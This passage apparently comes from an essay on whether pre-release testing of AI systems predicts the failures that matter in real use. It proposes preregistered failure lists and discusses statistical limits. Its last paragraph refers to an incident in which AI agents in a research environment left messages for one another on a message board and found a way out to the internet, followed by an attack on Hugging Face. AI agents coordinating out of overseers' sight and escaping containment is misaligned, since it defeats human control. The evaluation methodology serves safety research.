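None of these studies checked whether the failures it found also happened in ordinary use. The main question is therefore still open, because a test might produce many alarming failures that customers never encounter and miss the ones that seriously harm them. Researchers could settle the question by having testers write down, before a release, which failures they expect and under what conditions. After a year of use, someone else would compare that list with the failures that occurred.

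The useful measure of such tests is the share of serious failures they predict, not the share of their predictions that come true. Suppose testers list 200 possible failures, and 40 failures occur in the following year. If 30 of the 40 were on the list, but only one of the five severe ones was, the tests gave warning of 75% of all failures but only 20% of those that matter most. Comparing the list with one written by experienced engineers who had not seen the test results would show how much the tests added to common sense.

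Developers who read a good prediction of a failure will usually repair the fault. If the repair works, the failure never happens and the prediction looks wrong. Researchers could avoid this problem by leaving some harmless faults in place, or by watching firms that were slow to install the repair. They could not ethically do either with a severe fault, so for the worst failures they would have to rely on evidence from milder ones with the same cause.

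There are also few severe failures. If five occurred and testers had predicted none of them, that result would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with tests that predict up to 45% of severe failures. Several developers would have to pool their lists and use the same definitions of severity for the results to be informative.

A quicker method is to use failures that have already happened. OpenAI could reconstruct its research environment as it was at the start of May 2026, before any agent had left a message for another, and ask outside testers to find out what would go wrong. If they found the message board and the way out to the internet within a few weeks, that would be good evidence that testing could have given the warning. The testers would have to be unaware of the attack on Hugging Face. Finding such people is difficult, and finding such AI models soon will be too, since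 newer ones will probably have been trained on the reports.
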